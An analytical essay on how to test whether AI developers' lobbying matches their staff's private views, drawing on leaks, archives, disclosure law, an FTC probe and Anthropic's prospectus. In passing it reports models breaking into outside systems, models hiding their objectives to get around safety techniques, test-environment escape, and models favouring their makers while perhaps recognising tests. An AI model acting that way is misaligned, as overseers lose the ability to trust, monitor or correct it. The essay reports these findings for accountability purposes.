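OpenAI and Korbak may be describing the same events. If Korbak gave METR something the company considers confidential, OpenAI could call that mishandling information, while Korbak could call it doing his job. Their disagreement would then be about what the rules allowed. According to the letter, the company was writing those rules "in real time" because nobody had conducted such an investigation before. Dated copies of the policy, or METR's account of what it received, could show whether he broke a rule that existed at the time.

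Nearly all the detail so far comes from the three, who have reputations to defend. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not answering point by point, so its silence shouldn't count as an admission, but outsiders can't check its claim of a pattern.

The first recommendation in their letter is that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The letter isn't about any bill, but this recommendation is relevant to legislation because Amodei's November plan would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. If OpenAI reduced METR's access while praising outside audits to lawmakers, its conduct would conflict with its public position. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify reducing that access, but they did not say it had done so.

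### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Curi also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Their support is stronger evidence than another resignation would be, because they risked losing their jobs. The episode also shows that a company can lobby for regulation while its own staff worry about its safety practices.

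People who sign, donate, leak or resign are not a random sample of a company's staff. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were a subset with strong opinions, money to give and presumably job security. A new employee on a work visa may have the same opinions but lack the money and job security. The donors to Bores made up about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's staff and 0.15 percent of OpenAI's, based on the LinkedIn headcounts.

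These kinds of evidence also overlap. The DeepMind engineer who gave Public First $250,000 signed the letter on pacing, as did Wang, Coxon and the Anthropic researcher who gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. Treating the donations, the letter, the resignation and the dismissals as four independent signs of unrest therefore counts some people more than once.

Not signing is even harder to interpret. Some employees disagreed with the letter, but others may never have seen it, may avoid all petitions or may have feared for their careers. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories signed anonymously, even though several of their companies' leaders had signed by name. Support for the letter inside OpenAI could therefore have been anywhere from about 3 percent of employees to almost all of them.

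Staff who agree with their employer's lobbying appear less often in the record because they have little reason to leak a message or write an open letter. Their equity could lose value under a strict law, which gives them a motive to agree. An anonymous survey of all employees about a specific bill, with a published response rate, would be far better evidence than any of the letters. Without one, the dismissals make the record harder to interpret, because if fewer OpenAI employees sign the next letter, the reason could be either fear for their jobs or reduced concern about AI.

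## Judging whether a company's positions match its internal views

In its June 2026 post on political advocacy, OpenAI wrote that its policy views "should be judged by what we say and do publicly". Public statements and actions are a fair way to judge whether a company keeps its word, but they can't show whether it asks lawmakers for something its own people think is unsafe. That requires evidence of what those people believe, which is scarce, so it's easy to read too much into a single leaked message.

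### Grading one claim

A reader can check a company in five steps:

1. State one claim about one bill or decision. Nobody can test "OpenAI is hypocritical about regulation". "OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024 matched what its own people thought of the bill" is narrow enough.
2. Date every item, including the version of the bill.
3. Note each speaker's authority, and whether they took part in the decision.
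4. List the rival explanations, and what each would lead you to expect in the record.
5. Grade the match between the position and the internal view.

There are four grades:

- Supported: the people who decided the position said much the same thing in private.
- Contradicted: those people privately said the opposite, or gave a reason that conflicts with the public one.
- Mixed: some insiders disagreed with the position, but nothing shows that the people who decided it did.
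- Unknown: no evidence shows what anyone inside thought about this bill or decision.

The same grades can describe how well a request matches the company's public position. In that case, "mixed" means only part of the request matches, and "unknown" usually means the public statement was too vague to compare with it.

Larkfield, an invented company, asked to replace outside audits with self-assessment. The request is graded "mixed" because a safety researcher privately had evidence against it, but the head of policy privately gave a sincere-sounding reason for it. If the head of policy had answered the researcher with "I know, but an audit would delay the launch", the grade would be "contradicted".

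Silence leaves the grade at unknown, because staff may keep quiet for reasons other than agreement.

### Rival explanations

A company that objects only to a bill's drafting should be able to name the clause and propose other wording, and it should be more supportive of a version that fixes the problem. Anthropic did roughly this on SB 1047, whereas the business coalition said no amendment could save the bill.

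Some people object to any law written for a specific technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules on fraud, contracts and liability for harm already cover new technologies, and that special statutes lock in early designs and protect established companies. Someone who believes this could oppose every AI safety bill and still worry a great deal about AI. But the argument relies on courts making companies pay for the harm they cause, so a company that asks a state to limit its liability, as OpenAI did in Illinois, couldn't easily use it.

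If an executive has changed their mind, their private statements should change at about the same time as their public ones, preferably with a reason given. Altman recommended a licensing agency in 2023, then in 2025 warned against government approval of models. Messages from early 2023 in which he called licensing a bad idea would be strong evidence against a change of mind, but none have come out.

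If people inside the firm honestly disagreed, its private records would show people on both sides, and its lobbying request would match the view of the side that won. This is probably the most common situation in large organisations.

A developer may oppose a rule because it is expensive, or support it because it will cost rivals more. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, who cited the EU's data protection law as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts suspected that he liked the law because large companies can comply with it more easily than small ones. They may be right, but he could also have thought the law was good for the public. A more useful test is whether a company ever supports a rule that would cost it more than its competitors.

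Fear of political retaliation, by contrast, could explain a real mismatch between a company's positions and its internal views. The company's leaders might want a strict law but ask for a weak one because the government could punish them. Anthropic had reason to worry, since in 2026 it faced export controls and a dispute with the Pentagon. If fear explained its weak draft bill, internal messages should show that the company wanted to ask for more, and it should ask for stricter rules where the federal government has less power over it. Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law fits that pattern, though it had other reasons to support the law.

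### How selective leaking weakens a document

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match and a mismatch at Larkfield seem equally likely before any leak. Suppose also that 30 percent of staff messages about audits criticise the company's request if there is a mismatch, and 10 percent do if there is a match. A message picked at random turns out to be critical. This is three times as likely under a mismatch, so the odds of a mismatch rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75 percent probability.

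Now suppose the message comes from a leaker who dislikes the company, reads 17 messages and passes on a critical one if there is one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁷, or 99.8 percent, under a mismatch and 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83 percent, under a match. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the probability of a mismatch is only 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. Even a genuine message with the same wording is then almost worthless as evidence, because a determined leaker would probably have found something like it either way.

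Selective leaking weakens a document as evidence much less when a sincere company would hardly ever produce it. Suppose the head of policy admits in a leaked message that the company's request is unsafe, and that 2 percent of messages would contain such an admission if the company's positions didn't match its internal views, but only 0.1 percent if they did.

| Document | How it came out | Chance under a mismatch | Chance under a match | Ratio | Probability of a mismatch |
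|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical message | Picked at random | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| Critical message | Leaker searched 17 messages | 99.8% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Admission by the head of policy | Picked at random | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 95% |
| Admission by the head of policy | Leaker searched 17 messages | 29% | 1.7% | 17 | 95% |

This calculation assumes that messages are independent, but real ones aren't, because several may come from one person or one argument. Its exact figures therefore don't apply to real leaks, and a second complaint from the same source adds very little evidence. The calculation still suggests asking how many messages the leaker could see and who chose which to release.

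Companies and lawyers also choose which documents to release, as OpenAI did with Musk's emails. If a hostile reader went through all 17 Larkfield messages and found no criticism, that would be strong evidence that the company's positions matched its internal views, but nobody leaks the results of a search that found nothing.

### What the tobacco and oil archives made possible

The best remedy for selective leaking is an unfiltered archive, and the tobacco industry's documents come closest to one. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* reports that two legal settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling require tobacco companies to publish internal documents produced in lawsuits over smoking. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million of them in its *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents* collection and has since added material from the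 opioid, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries.

An archive of that size lets researchers search by subject instead of relying on what a leaker found interesting. For example, *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of British American Tobacco, used 143 search terms to retrieve 7,987 documents and examined more than 1,784 in detail. It warns that emails and strategy papers may not represent the views of all senior managers and can reflect personal ambition and office politics. It still rates them a better guide to managers' thinking than interviews, which tend to produce self-serving answers.

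Even these archives have gaps. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* points out that they don't cover companies that nobody sued. The public record on AI has the same problem, since it includes many of OpenAI's emails but almost none of Google's. Tobacco companies also withhold many documents as confidential legal communications. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found no Philip Morris documents on addiction dated after 2006, so its claim that the company probably hasn't changed its view since then is an inference.

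The most systematic comparison of a company's private and public statements concerns Exxon. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's scientists had warned its managers about global warming since the 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that its critics had "deliberately cherry-picked" statements and invited people to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, classifying 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. These included every internal document the company had offered in its defence.

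In a 2017 study of ExxonMobil's climate communications, about 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times did, and 81 percent of the advertisements expressed doubt.

Supran and Oreskes also allowed for doubts that were reasonable at the time. They excused doubt that the planet was warming in documents published up to 1990, and doubt that humans were the cause in documents published up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. To check their judgements, they each separately classified a random sample of 36 documents, and they agreed on about nine in ten.

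Their method also shows why it matters which company made a statement. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and Mobil ran some of the advertisements before then. A strict test would compare each company's advertisements with its own internal documents. Anyone studying xAI and SpaceX, or DeepMind and Google, has to separate the companies' statements and documents in the same way.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested whether the company's scientists had predicted warming accurately. They compared the 16 temperature projections they found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003 with observed temperatures up to 2019. Because a projection could miss by assuming the wrong future emissions, they also compared the amount of warming for a given increase in trapped heat. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched the observations within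 the margin of error. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, and the average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with those of independent scientists.

### Why AI forecasts are harder to check

Nobody could yet do the same for a frontier developer. Exxon's scientists predicted temperatures, which thermometers measure every year. Suppose one safety researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and a colleague puts it at 0.1 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, that barely helps to decide between them, because the first estimate gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent.

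If a company adds safeguards because of an internal warning about AI and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been mistaken or the safeguards may have worked. AI also has no equivalent of the UN panel's 1990 and 1995 conclusions, which Supran and Oreskes used to set a date after which doubt was no longer reasonable.

Narrower internal forecasts are easier to check. For example, events can refute the claim "This model can't break out of its test environment" within weeks. If a company told a legislature that its tests were reliable while its own records showed that such predictions kept failing, the gap between its statements and its records would look much more like Exxon's. But that gap would still concern the risk rather than the bill, because an engineer who is right about a danger can still misjudge whether a particular law would reduce it.

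### What researchers can measure

Most academic work on AI lobbying measures companies' influence rather than whether their stated positions match their internal views. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts about how companies affect US policy. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

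| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. They are still a useful warning to anyone relying on lobbying reports and letters, which mainly capture advocacy.

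Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying that produces a good law doesn't count. Most of the experts did not think US policy amounted to capture in early 2024, and Wei and colleagues caution against declaring it while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies with something to gain. Most of the experts worried about rules that are too weak, the opposite of David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic.

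Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less cautious. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around four events, including the final EU AI Act negotiations. One of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The method is unsuitable for judging sincerity because it counts that claim as a sign of capture whether the speaker believes it or merely finds it useful. The total also depends on what journalists chose to report.

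Public comments to federal agencies offer a larger and less filtered sample. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

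Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue similarly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), comparing such calls to a "deny and delay" playbook from earlier policy fights and noting that AI companies influence much of the evidence themselves. The citation counts are weak support for the charge, because a company may know something from running its own models that no paper describes, and the business category covers every kind of firm, not just frontier developers. It would be more revealing to ask a company that wants more evidence what result would change its mind, and whether it will let outsiders collect that evidence.

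### Scorecards

Several groups grade the companies. The most detailed assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. It concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments.

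The index counts policy engagement as one of ten indicators in a category called information sharing, and gives no separate letter grade for lobbying. Anthropic got a B+ in that category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. A company could raise its grade by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot, without changing its lobbying. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's draft bill leaked and before OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It doesn't grade Microsoft.

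One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, though the published grades are averages, so one expert's opinion can't have decided them alone. The index's publisher is also a campaign group.

The tracker *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) rated Anthropic's policy recommendations as better for safety than other companies' but criticized them for lacking "real regulation". Anthropic has since proposed much more, so it is worth checking a scorecard's date before quoting it.

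### Using AI systems for this work

An AI system is an obvious choice for reading thousands of emails or several versions of a bill, but it may favour the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which company's model had written it.

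Some stories are worse than others and some models are more positive about everything, so the researchers corrected for both. On their scale, a model scores 0 if it treats its maker like any other company, and 1 if it is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, and left out Microsoft because too few of its models were available.

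The score measures a difference in treatment, so it doesn't show whether xAI's models were too kind to xAI or too hard on everyone else. The study also doesn't establish the cause, which could be deliberate training, a side effect of training or a tendency the models developed on their own. At all four companies with a significant bias, the newest model showed the least bias. That may be progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested.

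Finke and Casper advise researchers to use AI systems from more than one company on politically sensitive subjects, or to use none at all. Asking for exact quotations from leaked documents and checking them against the originals also helps, because a slightly favourable summary is much harder to notice than a wrong quotation.

### Grades for six companies

The table grades one decision by each company against both the company's public position and what is known of its internal views.

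| Company and decision | Match with public position | Match with internal views | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: opposing SB 1047, August 2024 | Mixed | Mixed | OpenAI preferred federal rules, as Altman had in 2023, but named no federal bill that required licences or testing. Some developers' staff publicly backed the bill; no private message about it from Altman or Kwon has come out |
| Anthropic: draft federal bill, October 2026 | Contradicted | Unknown | Four months earlier Anthropic had told Congress to override state laws only with a strong federal regime. Amodei called the clause too broad, but in public and after the leak |
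| Google: asking for preemption, March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Pichai had called for regulation without naming a rule that this request would breach. No staff view on preemption is public |
| Meta: asking for a pause on new EU digital laws, 2026 | Supported | Unknown | Meta had openly refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its AI division's chief scientist signed the letter on pacing AI, which doesn't mention EU law |
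| Microsoft: backing the ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Mixed | Unknown | Its lobbyist had said that it preferred a national law, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating one |
| xAI: signing only the safety chapter of the EU code, July 2025 | Supported | Unknown | xAI openly objected to the other chapters. Musk's admission in court that xAI creates a safety risk doesn't mention the code |

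OpenAI's "mixed" grade for internal views is the least certain, because the signatories of the employees' letter on SB 1047 included former staff. If none of them were current OpenAI employees, the grade would change to "unknown."

Anthropic's rating is "unknown", even though the draft clearly conflicts with its published framework, because both are statements the company made to lawmakers. Neither shows whether the people who wrote the preemption clause thought it was safe, wanted it for commercial reasons or feared the administration. Amodei's later criticism doesn't settle this either, because by then he had strong reason to distance himself from the text.

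The Future of Life Institute judged Google DeepMind and xAI more harshly because it compared their leaders' general reassurances with their overall conduct, while the table covers one decision at a time. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which would be a good reason to doubt xAI's commitment to the chapter it signed. But xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the institute may have missed some evidence.

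The institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The lack of leaks about Meta's lobbying is therefore especially weak evidence that its staff agree with that lobbying.

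## What authorities can make companies disclose

Nobody outside Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI knows what the people who set those companies' positions on safety legislation said about it in private. Lawmakers, regulators, courts and investors can make companies disclose more, but they got those powers mostly for other purposes, such as protecting consumers or shareholders, and few of the powers cover lobbying directly.

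### Asking lobbyists which side they are on

Congress decides what goes into federal lobbying reports, which have no field for a company's position on a bill. Some states do collect positions. Colorado lobbyists must say whether a client is supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, and Iowa lobbyists declare themselves for, against or undecided. Massachusetts, Montana and Nebraska also collect positions. California, where developers fought over SB 1047 and SB 53, does not collect this information.

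A federal rule like Colorado's would answer a few open questions, such as which side OpenAI took on S.3312, a bill its outside lobbyists listed. It would show much less about how companies bargained over a bill's text. Anthropic could truthfully have ticked "amending" for SB 1047 in July 2024, and so could a company trying to remove every duty in the bill.

Requiring lobbyists to attach any letter or draft text they send to a congressional office would reveal far more, but quarterly reports would still be slow. Anthropic was offering its draft federal bill in September 2026, so the text would have been due on 20 October, four days after Politico published the leaked copy. Companies could also avoid the rule by making requests by phone, and congressional staff might lose some candid technical help.

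The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying. But the Supreme Court upheld federal lobbying disclosure in 1954, and in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the rule requiring associations to name members who help fund and direct their lobbying. Requiring companies to state their position on a disclosure form would probably survive a challenge. Requiring them to publish drafts would be harder to defend because it is more intrusive.

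### Naming political donors

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules for election money and better enforcement of the requirement that outside groups spend independently of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. That would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, because the framework is based largely on the court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC. Disclosure is a more realistic goal, since eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in the same case.

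Opponents of donor disclosure argue that publishing names exposes people to harassment and so discourages them from supporting unpopular causes. The Supreme Court has taken this concern seriously since 1958, when it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to disclose its membership lists. In 2021 it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors, because the rule was not narrowly tailored to the state's needs.

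The worry is reasonable for an OpenAI engineer who gives $500 to a group campaigning against the company's president, but much less so for someone who gives $12.5 million. A high reporting threshold would therefore address much of the objection.

The DISCLOSE Act, which members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would make groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more. That could reveal who gave Public First Action the roughly $60 million that didn't come from Anthropic. But the bill has exempted donors who bar a group from spending their money on elections, as Anthropic did. A company could therefore give $40 million on those terms without anyone having to disclose it, even though the gift would free other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic announced its own gifts voluntarily.

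Any of these rules would also need a Federal Election Commission with enough members to enforce it.

### What a whistleblower can safely report

Whistleblower laws can override the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI once used, but only for certain people and subjects.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate |
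| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a person inside the company |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the Commission's AI Office; the public in limited cases |

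SB 53's whistleblower protections cover the fewest people. An earlier version would have protected contractors and advisers, but the final law excludes even most employees. A software engineer or policy adviser who doesn't work on safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking but usually not those who report a danger that no law forbids. The federal bill would close most of that gap.

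None of these laws treats lobbying for a weak bill as wrongdoing. If the head of policy at Larkfield, the invented company, admitted in a message that its request to lawmakers was unsafe, an employee who gave the message to a reporter would probably have no protection. But SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher who knew that the company had misled a legislature about the dangers of its models could report that to the attorney general.

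Whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger depends as much on who receives the report as on its subject. METR, the research organisation that OpenAI asked to audit the Hugging Face incident, is a private body and not an authority, so a safety employee who told METR about a danger probably wouldn't be protected, however serious the danger was.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but might find it hard to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

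Reports to authorities also stay mostly confidential. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received under SB 53, without identifying details. The summaries will show roughly what staff are worried about, but perhaps not where they work.

### Legislative subpoenas

A congressional committee with subpoena power can demand documents and sworn testimony on any subject Congress could legislate on, so it is the authority best placed to find out what a company's leaders privately thought of a bill. In 2021 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and two trade associations about climate change, and it later published internal messages about how the companies' public pledges compared with their plans.

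The party that controls a congressional committee decides whether to use its subpoena power. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so they could seek AI companies' messages about preemption. A company could hold out for a long time, because the committee can refer it for contempt but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its political strategy.

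Committees choose which documents to publish, so their releases can be as selective as leaks. A committee could reduce this selectivity by demanding every message specific executives sent about one bill between two dates, then publishing them all with only trade secrets removed. Outsiders could then analyze them much as Supran and Oreskes analyzed Exxon's documents.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the company, reports that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation involving OpenAI. The investigation concerns Sam Altman's business interests, and nothing public suggests that it covers lobbying. State legislatures can issue subpoenas too, so California's could use one to find out what developers said internally about SB 1047.

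### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for documents. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

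The FTC can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers. If a developer told customers that its tests were reliable while its own staff were recording failures, that could count as deception. Telling a senator the same thing probably wouldn't, because the senator isn't a customer. The documents on incidents and safeguards could still show what staff believed about the risks, which is part of what an outsider needs to know.

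But the agency generally has to keep what it collects confidential, and the public usually sees only what appears in a complaint or settlement. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, as it did in 2024 to examine large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. It can publish the findings, so a study of developers' safety claims could give the public more information than the present investigation will.

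The investigation also shows how a government could use a demand for documents to punish a company for its views. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, serves in an administration that openly dislikes Anthropic's politics, and the agency sent its demand for testimony on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. Nonprofits made a similar complaint about subpoenas from OpenAI in 2025. But the FTC is also investigating OpenAI, and both companies' models had broken into outside systems, so the agency had good reason to ask questions whatever the administration's motives.

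### California's agreement with OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured in October 2025. In return, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a signed agreement that left OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in control of the business. The agreement also required the foundation to give a safety and security committee adequate staff and resources, and to add a director who did not sit on the company's board.

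OpenAI met the last condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that the company met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

The agreement lets Bonta check whether the safety committee functions, but its terms cover governance rather than lobbying. It applies only to OpenAI, because Google, Meta and the others didn't start as charities. Bonta's office has separately said it is investigating the Hugging Face incident.

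The deal is still a useful precedent. An official whose consent a company needs can ask for disclosure in return, without waiting for new legislation.

### What Anthropic has to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement or a misleading omission, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026.

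*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company share this concern. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they behave might decline.

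Anthropic also warned that its positions on regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company said it had backed political groups and expected to continue doing so.

Securities law doesn't require Anthropic to list the bills it lobbied on or the changes it sought. Its lobbying spending is also too small to matter to investors by size alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, about 0.02 percent of its revenue.

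Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The omission reflects a gap in the law more than a failure by Anthropic to comply with it, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

### Why risk warnings are weak evidence of belief

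Lawyers draft risk sections partly to prevent lawsuits. An investor who loses money can't easily claim that the company hid a danger it had already described, so lawyers have reason to include every danger they can think of. The first page of Anthropic's filing lists lawyers from two outside firms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of AI developers whose leaders fear a catastrophe would include a warning about one, and so would 85 percent of those whose leaders don't. A reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a developer's leaders were afraid would raise that to only about 53 percent after finding the warning.

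But Anthropic also wanted the prospectus to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. The prospectus could therefore overstate or understate how alarmed the executives are.

Specific statements about what the company will do are more informative. Mowshowitz read the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but to little else that would slow it down unless the whole industry joined in. The plan Amodei published a month later mostly fits that reading, though its voluntary waits go a little further.

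Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning weakens the case for relying mainly on liability, which the company had asked California to do in 2024.

### What shareholders can ask

Shareholders often propose that large companies publish their lobbying spending, including payments to trade associations. A federal rule, 14a-8, requires companies to put qualifying proposals on the ballot for the annual meeting. The votes are usually advisory, but support from a large minority can embarrass a board into publishing more.

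That route may soon close, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed on 16 September 2026 to rescind the rule. The SEC argued that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law should govern shareholder proposals (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). No state requires companies to publish such proposals, as the Pulitzer Center notes in *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

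The SEC estimated that rescinding the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year but did not put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), an appeal by an investor advocate who opposes the change. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season.

Anthropic's new shareholders may therefore never get to use the rule. It requires even large investors to have held their shares for at least a year, so someone who bought at the listing couldn't qualify before late 2027. New shareholders would also need the founders' support to win a vote, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Founders also control the votes at Meta and Alphabet.

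The SEC could instead require every listed company to disclose its political spending, but Congress has used annual spending laws to block such a rule since 2015. The House's bill for fiscal year 2026 would again block disclosure rules for political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt groups and trade association dues, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter on House FY26 FSGG appropriations* (2025). The record is most likely to omit a company's name when the money goes through tax-exempt groups or trade associations.

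### The lawsuit built on executives' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI units in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI.

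The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. They call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No California statute appears to ban either practice by name, so the nonprofits will have to persuade a judge that existing law covers them.

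They must also show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that a group can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and resources to counter a harmful practice.

Much of the complaint quotes the companies themselves. The nonprofits cite Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's warning about insurance. These statements are reasonable evidence that the speakers recognised a danger, but some are old. Altman's prediction that AI would probably end the world dates from 2015, so it shows little about what OpenAI's leaders believe now.

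By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. If the case proceeds, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents about what executives knew. Judges often let companies keep such documents sealed until trial, and the companies could again claim that the First Amendment protects messages about political strategy.

A victory based on executives' warnings could also leave outsiders with less evidence in future, because lawyers would then advise executives to stop giving them. SB 53 doesn't require executives to share their personal opinions.

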